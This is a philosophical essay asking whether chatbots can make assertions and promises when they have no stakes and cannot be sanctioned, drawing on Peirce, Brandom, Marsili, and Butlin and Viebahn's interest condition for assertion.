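# Assertion and commitment in systems that cannot be punished and have nothing at stake

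## Assertions, commitments, sanctions and stakes

Assertion is the speech act of putting a claim forward as true. Many philosophers hold that it commits the speaker to the claim, which means that she has to defend it or withdraw it, and that others may hold it against her if it was false. A promise also commits the speaker, but to a course of action.

Chatbots produce sentences that look like assertions and promises. A chatbot lets people converse with a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and, usually, to answer in ways that people prefer. Suppose a visitor to a city asks a chatbot about the local museum, and it answers, "The museum opens at ten on Sunday." The visitor asks for a reminder the day before, and the chatbot adds, "I will remind you on Saturday." If no reminder comes and the museum turns out to be shut, the visitor has lost a morning, but it is hard to say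 what the chatbot has lost. Some philosophers conclude that such a system asserts nothing and commits itself to nothing, and a few conclude that its words mean nothing. Others answer that a speaker can assert things and make commitments without stakes or exposure to sanctions. A speaker has stakes if its own interests can gain or lose through what it says. Sanctions are the responses, usually penalties, that a speaker gets for what it said.

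Deb Roy, a professor of media arts and sciences at MIT, brought the worry to a general readership in a February 2026 Atlantic essay, *Words Without Consequence*. Roy (2026) warned that people are learning to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". In a passage that MIT News quotes, he names social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation as the forces that normally give speech its consequences, and writes that they "presuppose a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". He thinks a language model is not such an agent. The passage describes a speaker that can be penalized, that lasts long enough to receive the penalty, and for which things can be bad. A chatbot may fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

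### Uttering, meaning, asserting and being bound

A sound technician who says "The museum opens at ten on Sunday" into a microphone to set the level utters a meaningful sentence but makes no use of its meaning. A string of numbers would have worked as well. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) uses a similar case, with a sentence about the capital of Chad, to show that a meaningful utterance can fall short of assertion. An actor who says the museum sentence on stage does use its meaning, since another character may hurry to get there by ten. But she tells the audience nothing about a real museum, and a spectator who turned up on Sunday and found the doors shut would have no complaint against her. A ticket clerk who says the sentence to a caller, and believes it, asserts it. If the clerk rings back five minutes later to say that she misread the timetable, she no longer has to defend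 the claim, although she did make it.

An assertion has force as well as content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry traces this distinction to the logician Gottlob Frege, who noticed that a sentence can occur inside a longer one without anyone asserting it. Someone who says "If the museum opens at ten on Sunday, we can have breakfast first" does not assert that it opens at ten. J. L. Austin, the founder of the general theory of speech acts, later distinguished between saying something meaningful, what a speaker does in saying it (asserting, asking, warning), and the effect on the hearer. The visitor sets out on Sunday morning because of the chatbot's sentence, but an overheard line from a play could have sent him there too, so the effect does not settle whether anyone asserted anything. Starting the chatbot's output with "I hereby assert that" would not settle it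 either. Donald Davidson argued that no conventional sign can guarantee force, because liars, jokers and actors would use the sign as well.

Commitment has two parts, which Marsili (2024) separates in *The definition of assertion*. The first is accountability, which means that other people may criticise or penalise the speaker if the claim is false. The second is discursive responsibility, the duty to defend the claim against a fair challenge such as "How do you know?" and to withdraw it if the defence fails. Marsili uses a malicious guess to illustrate accountability alone. A man at a dinner bets aloud that two absent colleagues are in bed together, although he knows that he never invited one of them and that the other is at the office doing paperwork. He can dismiss "How do you know?" because he was only guessing, but the others may blame him for saying something false. Someone who agrees,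 for the sake of debate, to defend a thesis she openly rejects has only discursive responsibility. She must answer challenges, but nobody may blame her if the thesis is false.

An ordinary assertion brings both. Marsili adds that the speaker must present the claim as true, drawing on an example by the philosopher Peter Pagin. A person who says "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed" takes on the commitment without quite claiming that Socrates never existed. So a speaker can be bound by a claim she has not asserted. Speakers are also bound by claims they lack adequate grounds to make. The clerk who gives an opening time without looking it up must answer for it like anyone else, but she has no entitlement, the standing that adequate grounds give a speaker and that lets others rely on her.

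A promise to send a reminder commits the speaker differently from a claim about the museum's opening hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gary Watson's proposal that someone who promises is committed first of all to making something happen, while someone who asserts is committed to the defensibility of a claim about facts that do not depend on her. Both have further duties if somebody queries them or things go wrong. A speaker who learns that the museum is shut on Sundays can withdraw the claim, and may owe nothing more. Withdrawing "I will remind you on Saturday" on Sunday morning is too late to help. A promise also requires something that will still be there on Saturday and able to act. If the chatbot cannot start a conversation by itself, or if the product keeps no record of the exchange, no reminder will come, even if the system cares a great deal about keeping its word.

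### Four things a speaker may lack

People who say that a chatbot has nothing at stake, or that no one can punish it, may mean any of four things: that it has no interests, so no outcome is good or bad for it; that it receives no penalties; that nobody has the right to hold it to account; or that penalties aimed at it fall on someone else or have no effect.

Human speakers show that these differ. A stranger in the street sends a tourist the wrong way to the station, for fun. The stranger has interests, and the tourist has every right to complain, but he misses his train, the two never meet again and no penalty follows. Accountability in Marsili's sense survives this, because it consists in other people's being permitted to criticise, whether or not they ever do. An editor who loses a libel case and whose insurer pays the damages has received a penalty and borne little of its cost. When the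 police in a dictatorship beat a witness for telling the truth, the witness bears a terrible cost, and those who impose it had no right to call her to account. (The philosopher Robert Brandom keeps a sanction such as a beating apart from one that consists only in a loss of standing.)

The four are not fully independent. A system can bear a cost only if some outcomes are worse for it than others, so a system without interests bears no costs. It could still receive many penalties, at least in the thin sense in which a procedure penalises an output by scoring it down and making similar outputs rarer. Language models receive such penalties at some stages of their existence and hardly at all at others.

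### How a language model is trained and used

A language model has a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the model passages of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the passage is "The museum opens at ten", the model might give "ten" a probability of 0.05 after "The museum opens at". The program then computes an error, commonly the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.0 here. If the model had given "ten" a probability of 0.6, the error would have been about 0.5. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. As Tiehen (2026) describes in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, a model that has learned these probabilities can generate text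 by predicting a next token, adding it to the text, and repeating.

This stage corrects errors in predicting text. If the passage gives the museum's opening time as ten when it is really nine, the procedure pushes the model towards "ten". A falsehood that many people have written down therefore counts as a good prediction.

Developers then train the model further on its own answers. People rate or compare the answers, or a program checks them where checking is easy, as with arithmetic or computer code. A training procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Williams and Bayne mention when reporting an argument that human judgements of credibility do shape how these models are disposed to answer. A false opening time can get a low score, and the score changes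 the model. But a rater who does not know the museum's hours may well prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, so training penalizes false answers only as reliably as the raters or checking programs detect them.

The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The model takes the visitor's question as text and computes a continuation. If the visitor returns to the same conversation and types that the museum was shut, his complaint becomes part of the text the model continues, and the model is likely to produce an apology. The apology doesn't change the weights, so the next person to ask in a new conversation may get the same wrong time. A complaint can sometimes affect later answers, because some products store notes from earlier conversations and feed them into later ones, and a company may use complaints to train a later version.

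If a downward adjustment counts as punishment, a language model is therefore punished for error, because its training consists very largely of such adjustments. But it is nearly true that the model is never punished for the particular sentence that the visitor received, because any correction for that sentence comes later, if at all, and to a changed set of weights. Whether the adjustments count as punishment depends on whether the system has interests that they could set back.

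### The form of the argument

The case against machine assertion has a simple form:

1. A speaker asserts something only if it has S.
2. The chatbot lacks S.
3. So the chatbot asserts nothing.

The argument is valid, so whether it is sound depends on what S is. Several well-known objections take S to be something other than stakes. Williams and Bayne list three: that chatbots do not understand their words, that they have no beliefs or intentions, and that they cannot reason about other minds. Tiehen defends the third. He argues that language models learn statistical associations and cannot learn causes from them, so they cannot understand minds, which requires grasping what beliefs and desires cause. Since asserting requires an intention to affect what a hearer believes, he concludes that language models cannot assert. He takes no stand on whether they have other kinds of intentions. The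 writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in the Atlantic in June 2026, though it was more about consciousness than speech. As Toohey (2026) summarises it in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, the chatbot that a user talks to is a character in a generated dialogue, as fictional as a Julius Caesar generated in the same way. These objections and the argument from stakes do not support each other, because any of the objections might hold against a system with a great deal to lose, and all of them might fail against a system with nothing to lose.

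If S means actual penalties, the first premise is false, because the stranger who misdirected the tourist told him something and was not penalized for it. The second premise is also doubtful, given how training works.

Taking S to be exposure to bad consequences works no better. A dying man who names his attacker makes an assertion if anyone does, though he will be dead before anyone could make him suffer for a mistake. A defender of the argument can reply that he is still the kind of being that can suffer such consequences. That reply is reasonable, but it changes S to having interests.

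On that reading, many people will grant the second premise for present chatbots, though it rests on disputed views about consciousness and about what it takes to care. The first premise needs more support, because it isn't obvious why a speaker must be capable of faring badly in order to claim that a museum opens at ten. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn answer that a speaker must be open to sanction by those it talks to, which requires, among other conditions, that losing credibility be bad for it.

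Suppose finally that S is somebody's right to call the speaker to account. The first premise then has a long tradition behind it. Over a century ago, Charles Peirce described a person who asserts as liable to "the penalties of the social law" if the claim is false. The second premise is now the problem, because the fact that nobody punishes the chatbot does not show that nobody has the right to. A theorist who thinks that asserting gives hearers this right cannot start by assuming that the visitor lacks it, since that is what is in dispute. She needs a separate reason why nobody could have that right against a chatbot. The obvious candidate is that blame and penalties do not make things better or worse for the chatbot, which is again a claim about interests.

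Much of the argument's appeal comes from using S in different senses in different premises. Nothing follows from combining the claim that whoever asserts must be answerable to someone with the claim that a chatbot suffers no losses, though both sound right. Roy's version is better because he says that sanctions presuppose an agent who can end up worse off. That claim would connect the premises, and it is the part that needs defending.

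The conclusion varies too. "It asserts nothing" does not imply "its words mean nothing" unless words have meaning only where their speaker stands behind them. The actor's line is evidence against that, at least for words that other people already use in earnest, and Roy's own phrase, "meaning without accountability", implies that the words have meaning. "There is no commitment" can mean that the chatbot is not bound or that nobody is. The first can be true without the second, since a museum that puts the chatbot on its own website may have to answer for the opening time. If the product reliably sends reminders, the visitor may also have good reason to count on one even if nobody has promised it, just as people count on alarm clocks. Dizikes (2026), writing in *Q&A* in October, reported Roy's view that someone should be answerable for every piece of text in public life, even where AI wrote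 it. People and institutions could meet that demand whether or not the chatbot asserts anything.

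## Theories on which asserting makes the speaker answerable

Charles Peirce, the American logician who founded pragmatism, wrote that a person who asserts something false is liable to penalties, but he added two qualifications. The penalties may be only "those of the moral law", and the speaker escapes them if he has "a definite and sufficient excuse" (*Collected Papers* 2.315, quoted by Marsili). Peirce put the point more harshly in an October 1904 letter to Victoria Welby, an English philosopher of language, where he wrote that the speaker subjects himself to the penalties imposed on a liar.

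The qualifications show that Peirce meant liability, not actual punishment. A museum clerk who read the opening time off a misprinted timetable has an excuse and owes nothing, while a liar who is never caught is still liable under the moral law. Peirce also compared asserting with signing a contract and taking a binding oath, which bind the speaker from the moment of the act. But in his Harvard lectures of 1903 he compared it with laying a bet, because in both cases the speaker exposes himself to "evil consequences" if the proposition is not true. The difference between these comparisons matters when the speaker is not human, because a contract binds even a company that cannot feel anything, whereas evil consequences have to be bad for somebody. Peirce had no reason to choose between them, since the speakers he had in mind fit both.

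### Brandom's scorekeepers

Robert Brandom worked out the most detailed theory of this kind in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he describes making a claim as "exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible". The speaker has the authority to license other people to rely on the claim and repeat it, and takes on the responsibility to show entitlement to the claim if someone challenges it.

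Suppose the clerk tells a visitor that the museum opens at ten on Sunday. The visitor now keeps a kind of score for her. He counts her as committed to that claim and to whatever follows from it, for instance that the museum opens on Sundays at all and that its doors are shut at half past nine. He also keeps track of whether she is entitled to the claim, and he will normally presume that she is, because she works there. If his sister asks how he knows, he can refer her to the clerk, who then has the job of justifying the claim. The sister keeps her own score, and there is no official score to settle differences between hers and his. She has seen a notice that the museum closes on Sundays, so she counts the clerk as committed to the claim but not entitled to it. Since her brother has repeated the claim, she counts him as committed to it too.

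Speakers usually commit themselves to more than they have thought about. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the example of a person who claims that Paris is the capital of France and so cannot coherently deny that France is a sovereign country. Brandom illustrates how commitments can be independent of what a person thinks with the eighteenth-century British army, in which a man enlisted by accepting a shilling. Recruiting officers sometimes tricked men into taking one. Whatever the man believed he was doing, he had given the army the right to treat him as a soldier and to court-martial him if he left. On Brandom's account, undertaking a commitment means entitling others to attribute it to you.

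### From beatings to lost standing

The court-martial raises the question of how far the theory depends on punishment. In his first chapter, Brandom needs sanctions to solve a problem about rules. *Implicit Norms* (Salis 2019) explains that a person who follows a rule stated in words has to apply it correctly, and if that takes another stated rule, the regress never ends. So some norms must exist in what people do before anyone states them. These norms cannot simply be regularities in behaviour, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits indefinitely many rules, which Brandom calls the gerrymandering problem. And if the rule is just whatever people are disposed to do, nobody can ever get it wrong. Brandom therefore has to explain what it is for creatures with no word for "wrong" to treat an act as wrong in practice.

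On pages 33 to 46 he imagines a community without language whose members beat anyone who tries to enter a hut without showing a leaf from a certain kind of tree. The beatings, which are done with sticks, are how they treat the leaf as a licence to enter, though none of them could state the rule. John Haugeland, who is better known in debates about machines for holding that computers do not care about anything, had told a similar story in 1982. His creatures live in a herd, imitate one another and are censorious, meaning that each tends to suppress deviation in its neighbours. Haugeland thought norms could arise from this combination.

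On the simplest account, beating the offender with sticks is reinforcement. It makes the offender less likely to enter without a leaf again, just as a reward makes an act more likely. This account can be given without normative words, and it leaves some room for error, because what people do may differ from what their neighbours punish.

Brandom does not think beatings alone can explain what makes an act wrong. Any finite series of beatings fits indefinitely many rules, so the gerrymandering problem arises for punishments as it did for the behaviour they punish. Beatings can also be mistaken. A jealous neighbour may beat a man who is holding the right leaf, while another man slips in at night without one and goes unpunished. The second man did wrong because he deserved a beating, whether or not he got one, and "deserved" is a normative word. Appealing to the community as a whole does not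 remove the need for norms, because individual members give the beatings, and norms are needed to settle who is a member and whose verdicts count.

Brandom keeps the sanctions but drops the demand that they be described without normative words. He writes that it is "one thing to understand practical assessment as sanctioning" and another to reduce sanctioning to reinforcement. In his example, a community punishes anyone who enters a hut without the required leaf by barring him from the weekly festival. Unlike a beating, which is an external sanction, the ban is internal. It requires no physical force, but it takes away his right to attend, so he does something else wrong if he turns up.

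In a given community, the ban may work only because someone at the festival gate would use force. But the response to gatecrashing could instead be a further loss of rights, and Brandom sees no incoherence in a system where every sanction is of this kind. It may be, in his phrase, "norms all the way down". Such a sanction still takes away an offender's right to attend even if he hates festivals and so loses nothing he values.

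In *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, Joseph Heath, whose reading of the chapter Salis follows, calls it one of the most unsatisfactory in the book. He also points out that the sanctions parents use to raise children often look external, as when a parent won't pass a child something until the child asks nicely. Even if a mature practice could run on internal sanctions alone, people may need external ones to learn it.

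### Hattiangadi's objection

Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2003 that the account fails anyway, using an example that Salis reports. John points at something and says that it is red. Emma hears him, becomes disposed to punish him in certain circumstances, and later does so. Her punishment is consistent with his having violated either a commitment to "that's not blue" or a commitment to "that's not grue". "Grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented colour word, which applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things otherwise.

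Hattiangadi thinks none of the possible replies works. If Emma has only dispositions to punish, they fit too many rules to settle which commitment John violated. If she can discern which one he violated, the commitment must already exist, but Brandom regards norms as "creatures of ours". If the commitment exists because we, the interpreters, describe the pair in normative words, then explicit norms explain the implicit ones and the account is circular.

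Salis replies that only an outsider would ask what John was punished for, because members of the practice already know. Emma's sanction is internal, so it changes what John may do and what others may expect of him. It takes place in an exchange where each acts on expectations that the other recognises. Salis also thinks that an account of norms need not build them out of something non-normative. Causal explanations also rely on unexplained notions, such as necessity and disposition, and nobody rejects those explanations for that.

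This clears Brandom of inconsistency. But if only the members of a practice can see its norms, there is no outside test for distinguishing a member from something that behaves like one, and people who ask about chatbots want such a test. The example also has a close counterpart in the training of language models. A rater who gives a low score to "The museum opens at ten on Sunday" may have found the answer false, curt, or badly worded. Training makes similar answers less probable without determining which fault the score was for.

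### Five readings of "sanction"

Brandom has two labels for sanctions, but the beating at the hut has at least five effects. It injures the man, keeps him from going in when he wanted to, causes him pain, makes him less likely to try again, and marks him as someone who has no right to enter. These effects usually occur together in human life, so writers can easily use "sanction" without saying which one they mean. For a language model, some can occur without the others, and which ones occur differs between training and use.

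| What the sanction consists in | A person | A language model in training | The same model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: the speaker ends up worse off | Yes | Only if the model has interests | Only if the model has interests |
| Thwarted preference: the speaker does not get what it was after | Yes | Doubtful, since training changes what the model tends to choose | In a thin sense, as when a user halts a task that the model is carrying out |
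| Pain: the speaker suffers | Yes | Only if the model can feel, which nobody has shown | Only if the model can feel, which nobody has shown |
| Reinforcement: the response makes similar acts rarer | Yes | Yes, many times over | Not while the weights stay fixed, though complaints can feed later training |
| Changed standing: the speaker loses a right, such as the right to others' reliance | Yes | Hardly, since nobody is yet relying on its answers | Yes, if it has such a right to lose |

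A requirement that speakers be subject to reinforcement is easy to satisfy. A spam filter that adjusts itself whenever a user moves a message out of the junk folder receives negative reinforcement for its errors, but few people would say that it had asserted anything about the message. The argument that chatbots can assert because training penalises them therefore relies on a condition that the spam filter also meets. Those who argue that chatbots cannot assert because nobody sanctions them must mean something other than negative reinforcement by "sanction".

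A speaker's standing can change without the speaker suffering. A newspaper may remove a retired contributor from its list of trusted sources without her ever hearing of it, and she still loses the editors' readiness to print a story on her word. Users can likewise stop taking a chatbot's word about opening times, and a hospital can bar it from answering questions about doses.

The entry in the table is conditional, however, because a thing can lose people's reliance without losing standing in Brandom's sense. People stop relying on a clock that runs slow, but the clock loses no right, since they used it only as evidence of the time and it never had the authority to give its word. The boy who cried wolf did lose standing when the villagers stopped treating his shout as a claim that could entitle them to run for the sheep. Only a party to the practice can lose standing in it, so the question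 is what it takes to be a party.

### Keeping score oneself

Brandom answers that the speaker must keep score too. In the 2018 lectures, he says that to understand a claim is to know what it commits the claimant to, what would entitle her to it, and what it is incompatible with. His usual contrast is a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things. The parrot may be reliable, but it makes no claim, because it does not treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet" or as ruling out "That's green".

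Unlike the parrot, a chatbot can draw consequences from what it is told. Suppose the visitor says that he is staying next door to the museum, and a few messages later asks how early to book a taxi there from his hotel. A current chatbot is likely to point out that he can walk. It has used his earlier statement to question his plan to take a taxi, which looks very much like keeping score. It may also question its own earlier answer because of something he says. Models differ in how consistently they defend and withdraw claims, and this has to be tested by experiment. The dispute is over whether such behaviour amounts to treating somebody as committed or only resembles it.

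Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues for the second view. He says that in a conversation with a language model, the human does all the scorekeeping. Three conditions define this asymmetry: only the receiver enforces standards of correctness, only humans bear accountability, and an output has practical standing only if humans take it up. Fenoglio holds that these conditions are structural, so more capable models would not change them. His criterion for undertaking a commitment is "positional". A speaker must have a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction it, and where it bears the consequences when they withdraw its entitlements. He thinks no behavioural evidence could establish that a speaker has such a position, but he leaves open whether future institutions might give one to an artificial system.

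Some of this is faithful to Brandom, for whom commitments are statuses that depend on how participants treat one another and can't be found by inspecting a system in isolation. But the three conditions do less to separate people from machines than Fenoglio supposes. If the clerk calls out the opening time in an empty room, no one else's score changes either, so dependence on uptake is not peculiar to chatbots. As for correctness, a chatbot can tell a user that he has the wrong day. One can reply that the correction counts only once the user accepts it. But a human's correction counts without being accepted, because the human already has standing in the practice. The reply therefore assumes that the chatbot lacks such standing, which is what the argument is supposed to show.

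Accountability is the substantive condition, and it can be read in the different ways the table distinguishes. If bearing the consequences of withdrawn entitlement means faring badly, Fenoglio has added a requirement that the festival ban does not meet for the man who hates festivals. If it means having fewer rights than before, people could impose that on a chatbot as soon as they had granted it any rights. The claim that capability is irrelevant also goes beyond Brandom, who excludes the parrot because of what it cannot do. On his account, abilities are necessary even if they are not sufficient, so an institution could not make a parrot a scorekeeper by decree.

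Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, also denies that chatbots really assert, though he accepts that they offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted. He calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", performances that simulate the structure of assertion with no one there to undertake the commitments. His main argument is that a human learns language among people who treat her as having undertaken a commitment and as answerable for it, whereas a model acquires statistical norms about which words follow which.

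Training a model does differ from bringing up a child, since a rater who scores an answer need not take the model to have given its word. But calling the training "statistical" adds less to this contrast than it seems to. Brandom's argument against regularities shows that fitting a description in terms of regularities is never enough to make something a rule-follower. Something can fit such a description and still follow rules, as people do, since neuroscientists can describe a learner's brain without normative words. Adults also correct a toddler's "that's red", and ask whether she is sure, well before she can answer for the claim, and she may come to have commitments partly because they treat her this way. If children acquire commitments like this, it is not obvious that a machine couldn't.

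A sceptic can still say that when users treat a chatbot as committed, the commitment exists only in the scores they keep of who is committed to what. People describe a chess program as planning to trap the queen, and Brandom would call any plans it has derivative, because they depend on the people interpreting it. Present chatbots' commitments may well be derivative in the same way, but the argument for this would have to rest on what chatbots do with the commitments of others, not on whether they can suffer.

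Brandom has left this open. He distinguishes sapience, the ability to use concepts and reasons, from sentience, the awareness that humans share with many animals, and in the 2018 lectures he speaks of "the challenges and prospects of artificial sapience in non-sentient (because nonliving) computers". He wrote that phrase before today's chatbots existed, so it isn't a judgment about them, but he probably would not have used it if he thought that only a being with feelings could make a claim. Sambrotta, who denies on inferentialist grounds that language models have sapience, notes that a 2026 article by Ryan Simonelli defends sapience without sentience for them on the same grounds.

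One can also apply Brandom's vocabulary to a model's sentences without deciding whether the model is bound by them. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) does this in a proposal for measuring overclaiming. A text overclaims when it asserts something more strongly than its grounds support, and readers may then use the claim as a premise in their own reasoning. The damage spreads the same way whether or not the sentence came from a committed speaker.

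### Marsili's definition

Brandom conflates accountability for falsehood with discursive responsibility, the responsibility to answer challenges. Marsili separates the two. He points out that accountability gives a speaker an incentive to defend her claims, since a false assertion can damage her reputation, but only discursive responsibility obliges her to respond. A speaker without interests lacks that incentive, but this does not remove any obligation it had to answer challenges.

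Brandom and Marsili also disagree about what counts as a challenge. For Brandom, a challenge must be an assertion incompatible with the original claim, such as "No, it opens at eleven." Marsili also counts questions such as "Is that true?" and "How do you know?", and tests whether an utterance is an assertion by asking whether such a question would be a legitimate response. The question sounds silly in response to "I am uttering a sentence", but only because the answer is already obvious. It is illegitimate in response to "Eat the damn cake!", because a command makes no claim to defend.

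Commitment is not enough for assertion, even with both components in place. The clerk who says that the museum opens at ten is committed to its not opening at eleven, but she did not assert that. Pagin's speaker declared himself committed to the claim that Socrates never existed, but he did not assert it either. Marsili offers tests for the difference. If Socrates did exist, nobody would call the declaration itself incorrect, and the speaker could add "and it is false that he never existed" without contradicting himself.

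His own definition is therefore that a speaker asserts *p* if and only if she utters an expression with the content *p*, thereby presents *p* as true, and thereby undertakes both kinds of commitment to it. Without the commitment condition, the definition would count conjectures as assertions, because a person who says "I conjecture that the human race will go extinct in ten years" also presents something as true, in that the conjecture is wrong if we survive.

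A chatbot's statement about the museum meets the first condition if its words have meaning, and it at least outwardly meets the second. Whether it meets the third is doubtful. Accountability in Marsili's sense requires no actual penalty, but he also describes it as liability to sanctions, typically loss of reputation. He leaves open whether the speaker must undertake the commitment knowingly and intentionally, and notes that some theorists want to allow unintentional assertions. If that requirement were added, whether the chatbot's statement qualifies would also depend on the chatbot's knowledge and intentions.

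### Definitions that do without liability

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* treats the question of whether a model that produces "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything as relative to a framework. The question looks different again if assertion is not a matter of liability. Timothy Williamson argued in 1996 that one rule constitutes assertion: assert *p* only if you know *p*. This rule concerns what a speaker needs before speaking, whereas commitment theories concern what she owes afterwards. A liar breaks the rule but still asserts, just as a player who moves a piece illegally may still be playing chess. The rule applies whether or not anyone penalizes violations. If chatbots know nothing, any assertions they make are improper on this view, but they may still make them. A defender of machine assertion has to show that the rule governs chatbots, which can't be settled from the rule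 alone.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) attributes to Michael Dummett the related view that the concept of truth exists to regulate the game of assertion, in which players aim to assert only truths and may criticise one another for falsehoods. A speaker who understands the game is typically motivated to avoid saying what she judges false. The motive need not be fear of a penalty, since people try to win at chess even with nothing at stake. But a critic may doubt that a chatbot has any motive at all.

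Robert Stalnaker described assertion in 1978 by its effect on what the parties to a conversation take for granted. Let *C* be the set of possible situations compatible with their shared assumptions. If someone asserts *p* and nobody objects, the new set is *C* ∩ *p*, the situations in *C* where *p* is true. Before the clerk says the museum opens at ten, *C* includes situations where it opens at nine, at ten or not at all. Afterwards, only those where it opens at ten remain. A speaker who cannot be punished can have this effect, and a chatbot appears to have it whenever a user continues the conversation based on its answer. But a person who says "Suppose it opens at ten" changes the assumptions in the same way, at least for a while, which is why Stalnaker did not offer the effect as a full definition.

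On the approach that goes back to Paul Grice's 1957 paper *Meaning*, asserting depends on the speaker intending the hearer to believe something, partly because the hearer recognises that intention. The man who names his attacker as he dies has this intention even though he can no longer be punished. A chatbot would assert only if it had intentions about what its users believe, and Tiehen denies that chatbots have such intentions. That dispute does not involve sanctions. Stakes could still matter, though, if only something that cares how things turn out can intend to change someone's mind.

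## The argument that a speaker must be open to sanction

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) contains the fullest defence of the view that only a speaker open to sanction can assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn hold that anything that asserts must produce outputs with descriptive functions, and that the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. In their view, a language model that has only learned to predict text produces no such outputs. They think a model that developers have trained further for correctness may produce them, but that nobody can sanction it.

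An output has a descriptive function if its job is to fit the facts, roughly as the heart's job is to pump blood because pumping is why hearts exist. A model that has only learned to predict text produces "The museum opens at ten on Sunday" because those words are a likely continuation, whether or not they are true. If developers then reward correct answers, or "grounded" ones (those that a supplied document supports), the model produces such sentences partly because earlier sentences like them were true. Williams and Bayne add that people keep using chatbots largely because the answers are informative often enough, which helps to explain why the products continue to exist. But if raters reward whatever sounds right, the job of the answers may be to satisfy raters, and any fit with the facts is a side effect.

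A fuel gauge has a descriptive function too, but it asserts nothing about the tank. Requiring that a speaker be open to sanction excludes such devices. The requirement rests on the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms, and that nobody takes part in it unless those norms are in force for them. Peter Pagin compares assertion to chess, which people cannot play unless its rules are in force. A two-year-old who pushes a bishop along a row has not made an illegal move. Some philosophers hold that the norms of assertion are in force for speakers who understand them, or who intentionally commit themselves to them. On either view, the dispute becomes one about what chatbots understand or intend. Butlin and Viebahn propose instead that the norms are in force only for speakers whom other participants can sanction for breaking them.

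As Williams and Bayne report the account, a speaker is open to sanction only if it meets three conditions:

- Tracking: the people it talks to keep track of its credibility.
- Sensitivity: it is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Interest: losing credibility is bad for it.

The museum clerk meets all of these conditions. Callers who get wrong times from her stop believing her, she notices when they start to double-check, and she may lose her job.

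Chatbots meet the tracking condition, because users can notice how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. People track clocks this way too, but Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller argued in 2018 that people can do more than predict from a machine's good record that it will be right. In what they call quasi-trust, the user thinks the machine ought to get things right.

According to Butlin and Viebahn, some chatbots might also meet the sensitivity condition, because raters' judgements shape them in training. Most of those raters are not the people who later rely on the answers, but this need not disqualify the chatbot. Similarly, a clerk who learned to be careful under a strict supervisor may now answer callers who never ring back, but her care still comes from other people's judgements of her credibility.

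The interest condition is the one that chatbots fail. Butlin and Viebahn offer no theory of interests, but they think a system would probably have them only if it was conscious or "cared about some properties of itself or its environment". They see little reason to believe that chatbots are conscious or care in this way. The journal accepted their paper in April 2024, so they were judging the systems of that time, but their view is still common.

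### The self-recalibrating thermometer

Butlin and Viebahn use an imaginary thermometer to show why the interest condition is needed. Users keep track of its accuracy by pressing a feedback button when a reading is wrong, and the thermometer responds by cleaning and recalibrating itself after a certain number of presses. Its readings also have a descriptive function. Yet it would be odd to say that the thermometer asserts that the room is at 21 degrees, or that users sanction it by pressing the button. Butlin and Viebahn infer that losing credibility must also be bad for a speaker.

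The thermometer lacks something that speakers have. We can test whether interests are the missing element by adding them to the example. Suppose experimenters trained a rat to press one lever when a room is warm and another when it is cold, logged its accuracy, fed it well while its record was good, and shocked it when the record slipped. The lever presses would have the function of describing the temperature, the rat would adjust its behavior, and a poor record would be bad for it. The rat would still not seem to assert that the room is warm.

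Butlin and Viebahn could accept this, since they present their requirements as necessary for assertion, not sufficient. But the rat example weakens the support for the interest condition from the thermometer example. If a device with interests added still asserts nothing, the original device must also have lacked something else, and that lack alone may explain the intuition.

A defender may object that the rat responds only to shocks and does not know that anyone is judging its credibility. That is true, but the thermometer responds only to presses of a button. If sensitivity requires the speaker to understand that others are deciding whether to believe it, the thermometer also fails that condition, and the example no longer shows that an interest condition is needed in addition to sensitivity.

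Another reason to require that a speaker have interests is that a penalty hardly seems to be a penalty if it leaves its target no worse off. That is plausible for fines and beatings, though Brandom counts a loss of standing as a sanction even when the offender doesn't mind it. A further reason is that people can take a stranger's word partly because the stranger has something to lose by lying. Without such incentives, the practice of taking each other's word might not survive among creatures who are often tempted to lie. This may explain why the practice exists, but it doesn't follow that each speaker needs the incentive. Honesty or habit can keep a person accurate, and training might do the same for a machine.

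### Speakers who escape penalty

People sometimes speak with no prospect of sanction for saying something false. If they are still making assertions, at least one of the conditions is not necessary for assertion or needs a looser reading.

Someone posts a single unsigned message on a town's message board, claiming that a local factory empties solvent into the river at night. If she made it up, she lied, and it is hard to see how she could lie without asserting something. But readers cannot keep a record on someone they will never recognise again, so the tracking condition fails, and she has no credibility to lose by posting. A regular pseudonym would change this, because readers would remember the name. Sanford Goldberg, in *Anonymous Assertions* (2013), argues that speakers and hearers may reasonably expect less of each other when few mechanisms enforce the responsibilities that come with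 speech. On this view, anonymity affects how far readers should trust the post, but the post is still an assertion. If chatbots are like the poster, the absence of sanctions is a reason to be careful about believing them, but it does not settle whether they assert anything.

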